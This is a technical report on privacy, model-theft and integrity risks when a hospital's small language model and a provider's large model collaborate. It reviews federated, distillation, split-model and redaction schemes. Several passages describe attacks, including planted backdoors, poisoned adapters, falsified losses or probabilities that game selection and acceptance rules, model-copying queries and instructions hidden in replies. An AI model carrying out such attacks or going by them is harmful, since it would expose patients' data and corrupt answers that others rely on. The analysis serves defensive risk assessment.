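# Security and integrity risks when large and small models collaborate across organisational boundaries

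## The two parties, their models and what each must protect

When large and small language models collaborate, they divide a task between them. A language model predicts text one piece at a time, and its size is the number of parameters, or weights, that training adjusts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models*, sort the research by four aims: performance, cost, privacy and trustworthiness. In the privacy research, a small model handles sensitive data locally and a large model elsewhere contributes general reasoning. The two models often belong to different organisations. One organisation holds the data and runs the small model, and the other owns the large model and will not share its weights. They exchange text, probabilities or other numbers, either to train a model or to write an answer together, and what one organisation sends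 can reveal more than it intended.

The running example is a hospital that keeps patient records and a 3-billion-parameter model on its own server. The hospital wants better answers about its patients than this model gives, and an AI company runs a closed large model in its data centre. In general terms, the hospital is the *private party*, the company is the *provider*, and anything sent between them to pass on knowledge is a *carrier*. Much of the literature uses "edge" or "device" for the private party's side and "cloud" for the provider's.

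Neither the hospital nor the provider can hand over what it has. In *Large Language Models over Networks*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) name healthcare and finance as domains that do not allow sensitive data to leave the local device. They put frontier models at hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, and models that run locally at a few billion, and note that the local models still lag on complex tasks. At two bytes per parameter, the hospital's 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics card. A 500-billion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so the hospital could not run it even if the provider shared it. The provider will not share it anyway, because the weights were expensive to train and it could not recall them once they were copied.

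Leaving the private details out of a question is of limited help, because the large model may need them to answer. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, assembled medical questions that cannot be settled from their public part alone. In one question about which drug to choose, the answer depends on "respiratory depression" and "pupillary constriction". The hospital would like to withhold those findings, but without them the large model can do little better than guess.

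### From text to a next-token distribution

Several carriers are by-products of the ordinary working of a language model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, write out the steps for a design in which a user's machine and a provider's share the computation:

1. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
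2. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and adds information about its position.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a step called attention mixes into every vector some information from the tokens before it, and a small network transforms the result. The vectors that one layer passes to the next are its *activations*.
4. The model multiplies the last vector by a large matrix, which yields one score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary.
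5. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the *next-token distribution*.
6. The program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and goes round again.

Softmax gives token i the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where z_i is the token's logit and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the distribution favours the top scores. Suppose the vocabulary held only "opioid", "alcohol" and "sepsis", with logits 4, 3 and 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 70.5, 26.0 and 3.5 per cent. Real vocabularies are much bigger, with more than 100,000 tokens in the Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues used.

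If the small model has a patient's notes in its input, its activations, logits and probabilities all depend on those notes, as does the token the program finally picks. The distribution reveals more than the token because it includes a probability for every possible token. In the toy example, a provider that receives the distribution learns that the small model gave "alcohol" 26 per cent, even if the word never appears in the answer.

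### Distillation, adapters and emulators

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher's distribution is available, training adjusts the student's weights to bring its distribution closer to the teacher's at each position, typically by minimising −Σ_i p_teacher(i) log p_student(i). If only the teacher's text is available, the student learns from the chosen tokens and gets no information about near alternatives. A hospital may distil the provider's model, with permission, to improve its own, and a competitor may use the same procedure to copy the provider's model.

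An *adapter* is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ of d rows and d columns as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is far smaller than d. With d = 3,072 and r = 16, W₀ contains about 9.4 million numbers and the two thin matrices together contain about 98,000, roughly 1 per cent. The hospital can train that many and easily send the file, but the adapter is derived from the patient notes it was trained on.

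Training an adapter for the large model would normally require access to that model, which the hospital cannot have. The provider can instead give the hospital an *emulator*, a compressed version made by removing some of the large model's layers and using distillation to make what remains behave like the original. The hospital trains an adapter on the emulator and returns the adapter to the provider, which attaches it to the full model. The emulator has to resemble the original closely enough for the adapter to work on the full model, but a closer resemblance gives away more of the provider's model.

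### The three things to protect

The first is the private data, which includes the hospital's training records and the notes in the small model's input while it answers a question. The risk to each should be measured separately, because a scheme that involves no training can still expose the patient under discussion. An attacker may not need the text of a record, since learning that a named person is in an oncology clinic's training data reveals private medical information.

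The second is the large model, including both its weights and its behaviour. *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on machine learning (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes an identical copy of a model from a surrogate derived from it. A surrogate can hurt the provider's business even if none of its weights match the original's.

The third is *output integrity*, which means that the answer is the one the agreed models would give when run as agreed, and that neither party nor an outsider has altered it. An honest run can still recommend the wrong dose, and a correct dose doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the run. The agreement has to list any permitted approximations, or an honest provider will fail the integrity test. Li and colleagues, for example, round the numbers before sending them and can restrict the vocabulary to one language, and they describe the outcome as only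 approximately faithful to the large model's own distribution.

### When a boundary is organisational

Yuan and colleagues call the line between device and cloud "a trust boundary, not a compute split". *PAAC* (2026), a system from an overlapping group of researchers, is built on the same view and uses the local model as a judge and privacy guardian. The distinction is useful because the techniques look the same in settings where trust hardly matters. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them, which saves time. In a cascade, the small model handles easy questions and the large one handles hard ones. Wang and colleagues list both as ways to cut cost.

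If one company owns both models and is entitled to hold the data, it learns nothing it could not look up when its small model sends a distribution to its large one. Copying the large model into the small one is ordinary engineering, and staff can check the logs on both machines if an answer seems odd. The company still has to guard against insiders and intruders, as with any system. If the hospital has the small model and the provider has the large one, sending the distribution discloses information to the provider, copying the large model may be a breach of contract, and neither side can inspect the other's machine.

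The risks depend on who controls each machine, what each party is entitled to know, and whether either can check on the other. A scheme's stated purpose is a poor guide to these facts. For example, Wang and colleagues classify a system as performance-oriented in which small clinical models vote on pathology reports and GPT-4 verifies the result. Patient text could also cross an organisational boundary in that system, depending on who operates that copy of GPT-4 and on what terms.

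### Who might attack

An *honest-but-curious* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider is honest-but-curious. The provider tries to infer the private notes from the public question, its own weights, the text generated so far and whatever signal the scheme delivers at each step. The hospital can also be honest-but-curious, if it keeps every answer and studies them to learn about the large model.

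A *malicious* party may also depart from the protocol. A malicious provider could send false probabilities, run a cheaper model than the contract names, or plant a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) in training material it supplies. A malicious hospital could return a poisoned adapter or submit queries designed to copy the model. Evidence gathered against an honest-but-curious provider does not carry over to a malicious one. Li and colleagues also assume a provider that follows the protocol, which excludes most integrity attacks from their experiments.

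Li and colleagues also consider an outsider, the *network observer*, who can watch, replay or modify packets but lacks the encryption keys. Authenticated encryption protects against this adversary but not against the provider, which must decrypt the numbers to compute with them. A vendor's assurance that all traffic is encrypted therefore leaves the hospital's main question open. *Another client* of the provider could also be an adversary. If the provider has trained its model on something the hospital sent, any customer can query that model and try to work out whose records it came from.

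These adversaries can also work together. Duddu and colleagues define *collusion* as explicit coordination in which adversaries carry out one attack and use its outcome to improve another. Someone who can add poisoned examples to the training data may increase the model's tendency to memorise, which makes it easier for a client to tell whose records were used in training. Two clients can also collude once the model is in use. One client, searching for inputs that make the model misbehave, collects thousands of question-and-answer pairs that it no longer needs and can sell to another client who wants to build a copy. Assessing each adversary separately will miss both cases.

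### Differential privacy

Among the ways to measure leakage of private data, differential privacy has the strongest mathematical footing. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 as a property of a randomised procedure M, which might be a training run or the release of a statistic. *Information Flows for Athletes' Health and Performance Data* (2024) gives the usual form. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of outcomes,

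Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Procedures typically achieve this by adding random noise. The term δ is a small allowance for breaking the bound. If δ is zero and ε = 1, one patient's data can make an outcome at most e^ε, or about 2.7, times as probable as it would be without that data. With ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981.

Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain person's data are in the training set. After seeing the output, the attacker can justifiably raise that estimate to at most 0.3 per cent if ε = 1, or about 75 per cent if ε = 8. Real attacks may fall far short of these limits, but the guarantee does not ensure that they will.

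Researchers disagree about whether an ε of 8 is acceptable. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, rates ε up to 1 as strong protection, up to 10 as reasonable, and anything above 10 as weak or none. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) applies the same tiers to synthetic data. The 2023 guide itself calls the middle tier an undocumented but widely used goal, and *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that Dwork recommended at most 1. The critics seem right about what the inequality guarantees, since an ε of 8 lets a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 grow to 75 per cent, which rules out rather little. But the 2023 guide makes the fair point that even a large ε can go with a substantial drop in what a model memorises about individuals. Whether that happens depends on the particular model, so the hospital has to test it with attacks.

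A value of ε also means little without its unit. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, arranges the relevant factors in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy together at the top. If the unit is one clinical note and a patient has eight notes, ε = 1 per note allows ε = 8 for the patient. Repeated releases add up in the same way, so eight releases from the same records at ε = 1 each can also total ε = 8.

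### The whole problem in one formula

Liu and co-authors, in a position paper of April 2025, state the design of such a collaboration as an optimisation under limits. In slightly altered notation:

maximise F(θ_L, D, θ_S, T) over θ_T, subject to

- M_p(D, θ_S, J) ≤ b_p (privacy leakage)
- M_L(θ_L, I) ≤ b_L (model leakage)
- M_e(D, θ_S, I) ≤ b_e (local computation)

T is the chosen way of collaborating, and θ_T is the weights it trains. F is performance on the task, θ_L and θ_S are the weights of the large and small models, and D is the private data. I is what the provider sends, and J is what the hospital sends. The original writes each limit as an epsilon, which could be confused with the epsilon in differential privacy. It also puts I in the privacy term and J in the model term, apparently by mistake, since the hospital's exposure comes from what it sends, which the paper defines as J.

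The hospital sets the limit b_p, its hardware determines b_e, and the provider sets b_L. Only the provider can compute M_L in full, because that requires the large model's weights. The formula doesn't specify how to measure leakage. M_p could be an ε from a proof or the success rate of an attack, but the two are not interchangeable.

The formula has no term for output integrity. A provider could return false probabilities whenever a certain drug name appears and still satisfy all three limits. If the drug is rare, average performance F would hardly change. Liu et al. allow for further constraints, and an assessment must add one that limits how far a named adversary can change the answers without the other party noticing.

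## Classifying a collaboration by what crosses the boundary

An assessment starts by naming the scheme and listing each value that each side sends (I and J in the formula). For each value, the list should record who receives it, how often (once, every training round or every token) and what data it depends on. The protocol description and the code are better sources for this list than the abstract, which describes the carrier that the method is about but often leaves out other things the parties send, such as a reported error score, the choice of questions or a whole model.

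### A taxonomy of carriers

The position paper *Towards Harnessing the Collaborative Power of Large and Small Models* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sorts collaboration schemes by the direction in which knowledge moves and by what carries it. During training, knowledge can move from the large model to the small one or the other way, and in either direction it can travel through distillation, synthetic data or parameters. A further group covers schemes that need both models for every answer.

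The paper also classifies methods by how much access they need to the large model. White-box methods need its weights or inner layers, grey-box methods need logits or similar scores, and black-box methods need only its finished output.

| Class | Provider sends | Private party sends | Access to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large to small, distillation | A ready-made student, or logits and activations | Nothing listed | Grey-box (white-box if the provider distils a student in-house) |
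| Large to small, generation | Synthetic data | Nothing listed | Black-box |
| Large to small, parameters | A smaller model or adapters | Nothing listed | White-box |
| Small to large, distillation | Nothing listed | Logits or activations | No label |
| Small to large, generation | Nothing listed | Synthetic data | No label |
| Small to large, parameters | Nothing listed | Adapters or trained prompts | No label |
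| Answering, split model | Activations | Activations | White-box |
| Answering, collaborative decoding | Logits | "Insensitive data" | Grey-box |
| Answering, retrieval | Finished output | Prompts | Black-box |

Some of these classes contain quite different arrangements. In the synthetic data class, the hospital may generate the data with its own model, perhaps under differential privacy, and send it to the large model. In other cases, the large model generates the data and the hospital steers it with sample texts, averages for each category, or scores. In the retrieval class, a small model finds documents and adds them to the large model's prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that the retrieval studies they cite ignored the privacy risk of doing so.

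The table needs corrections before a hospital can use it. "Nothing listed" is sometimes wrong. Distilling from the provider's logits requires a set of texts that both sides share, and if the hospital picks texts that resemble its patients' notes, the provider learns something from the selection. "Insensitive data" understates the exposure in collaborative decoding. The paper's discussion warns that most methods in that class expose private data directly to the large model, and it identifies CoGenesis, described below, as the one that withholds the sensitive part.

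The third correction is to add the missing labels for knowledge transfer from the small model to the large one. The provider already has full access to its own model, so the labels should describe its access to the hospital's. Uploaded logits give the provider grey-box access to the small model, and an uploaded adapter gives it white-box access if it also has the base model.

### Offsite-tuning

Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, introduced the exchange of adapters and emulators. It runs as follows:

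1. The provider divides its model into a few bottom layers, a long middle and a few top layers. The bottom and top layers together form the adapter.
2. It removes layers from the middle at regular intervals, always keeping the first and last. If it has the computing power, it then distils what remains so that its output vectors stay close to those of the full middle. The result is the emulator.
3. The hospital trains the adapter with the emulator frozen in between, and the provider puts the returned layers back around the full middle.

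The adapter here consists of the large model's own layers, so the provider does hand over some original weights. The method also works with LoRA matrices placed inside those layers.

The scheme makes commercial sense only if the full model with the returned adapter beats the tuned emulator. Otherwise, the hospital could keep the emulator. Xiao and colleagues tested this with OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the untuned model scored 23.4 per cent, the tuned emulator 24.8, the full model with the returned adapter 29.0, and ordinary fine-tuning 31.4. On SciQ, another science test, the tuned emulator scored 92.2 per cent and the full model with the returned adapter 92.9, so a hospital with a similar task would lose less than a point by keeping the emulator. The provider's protection therefore depends on an accuracy gap that varies by task, and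 the provider can't measure that gap on records it never sees.

Offsite-tuning also solves only part of the hospital's problem. The tuned model is in the provider's data centre, so every later question about a patient has to be sent there using another scheme, which needs its own entry in the inventory.

### Exchanging predictions on public texts: FedMKT and LaDa

In *FedMKT* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2024), one server and several clients exchange predictions about texts from a labelled public dataset that they all already have. The server holds the large model, and the clients hold small models of different kinds.

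Each client first trains a LoRA adapter for its own model on its private records. It then runs the tuned model over the public texts and uploads the logits and the loss for each text. The loss is high when the model predicts the right answer badly. Because tokenisers differ (one keeps "utilize" whole and another cuts it into "util" and "ize"), the server translates the logits by matching each token to the one with the closest spelling in its own vocabulary. For each text, the server then finds the client with the lowest loss and uses that client's logits only if the loss is also lower than the large model's. It trains an adapter for the large model on the selected logits and the public labels. Finally, it sends the large model's logits and losses to the clients, which use those logits only for texts where the large model's loss is lower than their own.

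FedMKT raised the large model's accuracy on a commonsense test from 39.5 to 71.8 per cent, with LLaMa2-7B on the server and four client models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the large model on all the clients' data in one place gave 69.5 per cent. On a test of word meanings, FedMKT reached only 61.3 per cent, against 70.4 for central fine-tuning. How much of the gain came from the clients is unclear, because the large model also learned from the public dataset's labels.

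The selection rule relies on losses that the clients report. A malicious hospital could report a loss near zero for every text, and the server would then always choose its logits. A careful server would recompute the loss from the logits and the public labels.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Reasoning Distillation Framework with Model Learnability-Aware Data Allocation*, build on this line of work with LaDa, a plug-in for schemes that share a public or synthetic dataset. The two models exchange written reasoning in place of logits. Both answer the same question x, the large model with y_L and the small model with y_S. The hospital then trains its model to minimise

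−log σ( β [ log φ(y_L|x)/φ_ref(y_L|x) − log φ(y_S|x)/φ_ref(y_S|x) ] )

Here φ is the probability that the small model gives to an answer, and φ_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of it, made after training on local records, gives to the same answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the small model is kept close to the frozen copy. Minimising the loss raises the probability that the small model gives to the large model's answer relative to its own. The provider uses the same loss with the models' roles swapped, so the large model learns to prefer the hospital's answer. A separate filter on each side predicts which questions are worth the exchange for that pair of models.

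Guo and colleagues gave three clients 1,000 private training examples each and shared 1,000 public questions, mostly about mathematics and reasoning, without answers. LaDa beat the best earlier method in every configuration, by 0.2 to 13.8 per cent. They found that a larger teacher did not always produce a better student.

For the inventory, the change from logits to text matters more than the accuracy. The hospital can compute its loss from the wording of the large model's answer alone, so the provider's exposure drops from grey-box to black-box. The hospital is exposed in a new way, because its filter chooses which questions to send to the large model, and that choice depends on a model trained on patient records. Corruption also looks easier to pass through this channel than through FedMKT's. The public questions have no answer key, and the filter selects for a drop in the training loss,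 which can happen whether the answer is right or wrong. If either model produces fluent but false reasoning, the other may well learn it.

### Sending adapters or whole models: FedCoLLM and CrossLM

FedCoLLM puts a copy of the same small model at every client and on the server. Fan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Co-tuning Framework for Large and Small Language Models*, describe a round in four steps:

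1. The server sends the current LoRA adapter to all clients.
2. Each client trains it on private records.
3. The clients upload their adapters and the server averages them, using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol by which it learns only the sum.
4. The server attaches the average to its copy of the small model. This model and the large one then distil into each other on a dataset that the server owns.

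The next round starts with the updated adapter. With LLaMa2-7B as the large model, the scheme reached 97 per cent of the accuracy of central fine-tuning on the commonsense test. The clients' small models gained less, scoring about 2 per cent better, in relative terms, than with plain federated averaging and no large model.

The provider ends up with more than FedMKT would give it, because it has both the base model and the averaged adapter and can query the tuned small model on any text, as often as it likes. Secure aggregation hides one hospital's adapter among several, but if only one hospital takes part, the sum is that hospital's adapter. The published pseudocode shows ordinary uploads followed by an average, so a hospital should check that the deployed software includes secure aggregation.

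CrossLM is the best argument for reading past the abstract. Later papers summarise it as a scheme in which clients give feedback on synthetic data, which suggests that only scores go up. In fact, as Deng, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Mutual Enhancement of Large and Small Language Models with Cross-Silo Knowledge Transfer*, set out, each client trains a small classifier on its private data and uploads the classifier itself. The server then does everything else. It picks a label and prompts the large model to write a matching text, for example with "Here is a positive movie review:". It runs the client's classifier on the result and computes a reward

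r = 2p − 1

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label. If p is 0.9 the reward is 0.8, and if p is 0.2 the reward is −0.6. The large model learns to write more texts like those with high rewards and fewer like those with negative ones, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. The server also ranks the texts by reward and variety, trains the classifier on the top quarter, and sends the classifier back.

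Average accuracy over four text-classification tasks rose from 76.5 to about 82 per cent for the clients and from 66.4 to 80.0 per cent for Llama-7B. The clients' classifiers had at most 110 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about a hospital's 3-billion-parameter model that writes free text.

In CrossLM, which Deng and colleagues describe as working without sharing the clients' private data, no record leaves the client. But the provider gets white-box access to a model trained on those records, and the hospital deploys a model that the provider has retrained. A hospital could ask for a variant in which it receives the synthetic texts and sends back only the scores. That scheme would have different risks, and Deng and colleagues' results don't show how well it would work.

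All five training schemes were tested on public benchmarks instead of real private data like the hospital's records. Liu and colleagues argue that this inflates results, because large models have already trained on similar material. Accuracy will probably differ for a hospital with unusual records, possibly by a lot.

### Schemes that need both models to answer

A split model is one model whose layers run in two places. In the common three-part version, the hospital runs the first layers on the patient's notes and sends the activations to the provider. The provider runs the many middle layers and returns its activations, and the hospital runs the last layers and picks the next token. During training, the parties also exchange gradients (numbers used to update each layer's weights). The provider receives activations for everything the hospital processes, but doesn't see the notes or the token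 as text. The arrangement is labelled white-box because the hospital holds the provider's own weights for the outer layers.

What crosses the boundary depends on where the model is split. If the provider also runs the last layers, it computes the next-token distribution itself, and in training it may need the correct labels from the hospital. The design by Li and colleagues (2026), whose steps are described at the start of the discussion of activations, is a recent example of this class.

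In CoGenesis, the private party separates the request's general instruction from its sensitive context and sends only the instruction. The hospital might send "Draft a discharge letter after treatment for heart failure" and keep the name, dates and doses. The large model works on the instruction alone, and the small model, which sees both the instruction and the context, finishes the letter. Wang and colleagues list GPT-4-turbo as the large model in the original experiments and work emails as the private data.

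If the models combine their distributions token by token, the large model must also receive each chosen token, because it needs the last token to compute its next distribution. The small model chooses these tokens partly on the basis of the notes. An inventory that lists only the instruction would miss those tokens.

### Sorting by aim, arrangement or beneficiary

Wang and colleagues' survey instead classifies the same schemes by aim, putting FedMKT and CoGenesis under privacy, and routing and speculative decoding under cost. The cost label is as poor a guide to risk as the performance label on the pathology system, because one entry under it pairs TinyLlama on a device with GPT-3.5 in the cloud.

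*A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts collaborations by system arrangement into pipeline, routing, auxiliary, distillation and fusion. These categories are helpful to an engineer connecting the models, but they don't show which way data flows. In one of the survey's pipelines, a small model extracts an order number from a customer's message and passes it to the large model. In another, a large model proposes recommendations and a small model on the user's device re-ranks them by recent behaviour. The first pipeline sends the customer's details to the large model, while the second can keep the most recent behaviour on the device.

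Classifying schemes by whose model benefits is more useful. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (Fan, Gu et al., 2025) distinguishes three settings, in which the scheme improves the clients' models, the server's model or both. Offsite-tuning improves the server's model, while FedMKT, FedCoLLM and CrossLM improve both. An assessor can use the setting to identify which model takes in material from the other party and therefore which to test for corruption. The classification does not cover schemes that train nothing, such as CoGenesis.

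Liu and colleagues' scheme seems the best starting point, because the hospital can log a carrier and attack it in a test. Noting the beneficiary alongside the carrier would also be useful.

### Routers, drafts and plain questions

A *router* sends each question to either the small model or the large one. It transfers no knowledge when the small model answers, but when it picks the large model, it sends the whole question as text. The hospital should classify it by the worse of these two paths. A router on the provider's side receives every question, including those the small model answers. Some routers choose a model for each token and must send the text so far whenever they call the large model, so a single difficult word can expose a whole note.

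Speculative decoding over a network looks like a privacy scheme, because the small model writes the draft locally. The usual rule accepts a drafted token x with probability

min(1, p_L(x) / p_S(x))

where p_L and p_S are the probabilities that the large and small models give it. If the small model gave "opioid" 50 per cent and the large model gave it 10, the token survives one time in five. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates more highly than the small one does. The final text then follows the large model's distribution exactly. For that text to take account of the notes, the large model must have the notes, so the draft protects nothing. If the provider applies the rule, the hospital also sends it the small model's probabilities. If the hospital applies it, the provider's distributions come down, which helps anyone who wants to copy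 the large model. The rule also trusts both sets of numbers: a tampered small model that reported 10 per cent in place of 50 would get its token accepted every time.

The last case that fits the taxonomy poorly is a small model that writes a question to a large one in plain language and reads the reply. The nearest entry is retrieval, with prompts going up and finished output coming down, although no one retrieves a document. The access is black-box, which suits the provider, but that label is of little use to the hospital because the small model wrote the question after reading the notes and may have included anything from them. Plain-text questions should therefore have their own row in the taxonomy.

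### Deployments

Liu and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that industry had rarely adopted these techniques. Their example of a deployment is from AsiaInfo, a Beijing company that employs several of the co-authors. AsiaInfo used large and small models together to handle complaints about wireless networks. Liu and colleagues report a better user experience and faster analysis, but they don't say what the models exchange or who operates each one, so the case can't be classified.

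Apple's 2024 system is easier to classify. Chen and colleagues report that a model of about 3 billion parameters on the device handles some language tasks and that complex requests go to models in the cloud, which makes the system a router. Apple also supplies the small model, so the user owns the data but controls neither the model that processes it nor the rule for what leaves the device. The hospital would be in a similar position if it bought its small model from the provider, and it would then have to treat that model as something the provider could corrupt.

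### The schemes side by side

The entries below are possibilities to test, and say nothing about how often an attack succeeds. "Up" means from the hospital to the provider.

| Scheme | Goes up | Comes down | What each side could learn | What each side could corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning | Trained adapter | Adapter layers and emulator | Provider: traces of the training records. Hospital: some original layers and the rough behaviour of the rest | Provider: the emulator it supplies. Hospital: the tuned large model |
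| FedMKT | Logits and losses on public texts | The same from the large model | Provider: how private training changed the small model's predictions. Hospital: the large model's distributions on those texts | Each: the other's model, through false logits or losses |
| LaDa | Choice of questions and written reasoning | Written reasoning | Provider: hints about the hospital's records. Hospital: how the large model reasons | Each: the other's model, through false reasoning |
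| FedCoLLM | Adapter, hidden in a sum if secure aggregation works | Updated shared adapter | Provider: whatever the tuned small model reveals. Hospital: some knowledge from the large model and the other clients | Provider: every client's small model. Hospital: the shared adapter and, through it, the large model |
| CrossLM | The whole trained small model | The same model, retrained | Provider: whatever the weights reveal about the records. Hospital: some of the large model's knowledge | Provider: the returned model. Hospital: the large model, through a classifier built to give false rewards |
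| Split model in three parts | Activations, and gradients in training | Activations, and gradients in training | Provider: the notes, if it can invert the activations. Hospital: the outer layers and the inputs and outputs of the middle | Provider: the answer. Hospital: the middle layers, in training |
| CoGenesis | General instruction, and chosen tokens if the models decode together | Logits or text | Provider: the task and hints about the notes. Hospital: some of the large model's behaviour | Provider: its contribution to the answer. Hospital: the final answer |
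| Router | The whole question, when it picks the large model | Finished text | Provider: those questions in full. Hospital: pairs of questions and answers to train on | Provider: those answers. Hospital: the choice of model |
| Speculative decoding, checked by the provider | Notes, drafted tokens and their probabilities | Accepted and replacement tokens | Provider: the notes and the small model's probabilities. Hospital: which drafts the large model accepts | Provider: any token. Hospital: the acceptance test |
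| Plain-text question | A question that the small model wrote | Finished text | Provider: anything the question contains. Hospital: pairs of questions and answers to train on | Provider: the reply, including instructions hidden in it. Hospital: the final answer |

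## Sending text to the large model without the private details

A small model that processes a patient's notes may be able to send a large model a request for help that doesn't mention the patient. If it can do so reliably, the hospital can use an ordinary chat service as the large model, without access to the provider's weights or probabilities. Staff can also read each message before it leaves, which they can't usefully do with a list of activations. Wang and colleagues divide such systems into "PII gatekeepers", which remove personally identifiable information from a request before sending it, and "all-info guardians", which keep the private text local and send the large model only requests for general help.

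### Placeholders

The simplest gatekeeper swaps each private detail for a label:

1. A detector on the hospital's server marks names, dates, places and other identifying spans, and gives each a type.
2. A program replaces each span with a typed placeholder and stores the pairs in a local table.
3. The provider's model answers the altered text, using the placeholders in its reply.
4. The program looks up each placeholder in the table and puts the original detail back.

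A hospital can replace private details with numbered labels before it sends text to the large model. For example, "Anna Weber, 81, came in on 3 March confused and unsteady" becomes "NAME_1, AGE_1, came in on DATE_1 confused and unsteady". The labels keep the sentence readable, and the numbers distinguish one person from another. But the large model can no longer tell whether the patient is 8 or 81, which may change both the diagnosis and the dose. The hospital could send an age band instead, though someone has to make that kind of choice for every type of detail.

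Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, measured how much plain redaction lowers answer quality. They took 237 real requests that people sent to ChatGPT or GPT-4 and asked a language model to judge whether new answers were at least as good as the original ones. GPT-4o-mini's answers met this standard 88.2 per cent of the time when it saw the full request and 77.2 per cent when it saw a redacted one. Typed placeholders might reduce quality less, since this redaction replaced every private detail with the same blank label and did not restore the details afterwards. The measured leakage was zero only because the team had defined the private details as whatever the redaction removed.

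A real detector will miss some identifying details. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 caught 95 per cent of those in education forum posts but also removed a good deal of harmless text. If the hospital's detector did as well and its misses were independent, a note with 20 identifying details would have a 64 per cent chance of leaving the hospital with at least one still in it.

### Rewriting the request

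In PAPILLON, the small model rewrites the user's request to ask for the same help without the private details. For example, a request for an email about a job at a named company in a named town became a request for a formal email to the human resources department of "a company". The large model answers the rewritten request, and the small model combines that answer with the original request. An automated search tuned the small model's prompts for both steps, rewarding good answers and penalising leaks.

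The leakage measure is the share of private details in the original request that a language model judge finds in the rewritten one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the small model, Li and colleagues report leakage of 7.5 per cent. Requests contained about three private details on average, so roughly one detail leaked in every four or five requests. Human raters agreed with the leakage judge 86 per cent of the time, and most disagreements were false alarms by the judge. They agreed with the quality judge only 65 to 71 per cent of the time, so small differences in quality scores mean little.

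The hospital's model is smaller than that. With Llama-3.2-3B, leakage was 24.9 per cent, and only 60.9 per cent of answers passed the quality test.

How well a small model hides private details also depends on the type of text. Another small model in the study, Mistral-Small, hid people's names more often than nationalities or company names, and hid details less reliably when they belonged to someone other than the user, as in a text for translation. Nearly everything in a clinical note is about someone other than the user. The test requests came from job applications, finance and quoted emails, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions are private but harder to extract. The 7.5 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about patient notes. The small model also sometimes removed too much or changed the subject. In one case, it asked about cheap transport when the user wanted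 an email rewritten.

### Asking for a sketch

In the sketch variant of *CoGenesis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the large model answers the general instruction with an outline, which the small model then completes. In the other variant, the two models exchange probabilities. *CoGenesis* used GPT-4 to invent users with profiles, past writing and activity logs, and tested the scheme on writing tasks for about 200 of them. GPT-4-turbo scored the results.

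The outline raised the scores of five small models by only 0.10 to 0.36 points. Fine-tuning helped far more. It raised the score of StableLM-Zephyr, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, from 6.88 to 8.30, and GPT-4-turbo's outlines added another 0.18. In a test with a different pair of models, people preferred the sketch scheme to a fine-tuned small model working alone in 27 cases out of 50, and preferred the small model in 20. A hospital with good training examples could get most of the benefit without contacting the provider.

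Zhang and colleagues did not measure what the general instruction reveals. Their data came with the general and personal parts of each request already separated, but a hospital would have to separate them itself. The line between the two is also unclear, since the hospital's earlier request for a discharge letter names no patient but does mention heart failure.

### Splitting the job

Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, leave the documents on the local machine and bring the large model's instructions to them:

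1. The large model sees the question and writes a short program. The program cuts the record into chunks and pairs each with a simple instruction, such as "extract the latest potassium value, and abstain if there is none".
2. The hospital runs the program. The small model works through the jobs in parallel, and the hospital discards those on which it abstains.
3. The hospital sends up the remaining results, each with an answer, an explanation and a citation. The large model either answers the question or starts another round.

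Splitting jobs matters because small models perform poorly on long texts and multi-part instructions. On LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records, a 3-billion-parameter Llama that exchanged messages with GPT-4o without splitting the job reached 48.2 per cent accuracy. The same pair reached 70.3 per cent with split jobs.

Narayan and colleagues wanted to cut costs, and they say they do not address privacy. The large model never receives the whole record, but it does receive findings from it, perhaps with the supporting lines. The cost gives a rough idea of how much text it receives. GPT-4o cost 30.1 cents per LongHealth question when given the whole record and 5.7 cents under Minions with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, though the 5.7 cents also covers instructions and the large model's output. Settings that improve accuracy tend to send the large model more text. On a test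 that combined LongHealth with questions about scientific papers, using smaller chunks raised accuracy by 11.7 points and multiplied the large model's input by 2.41.

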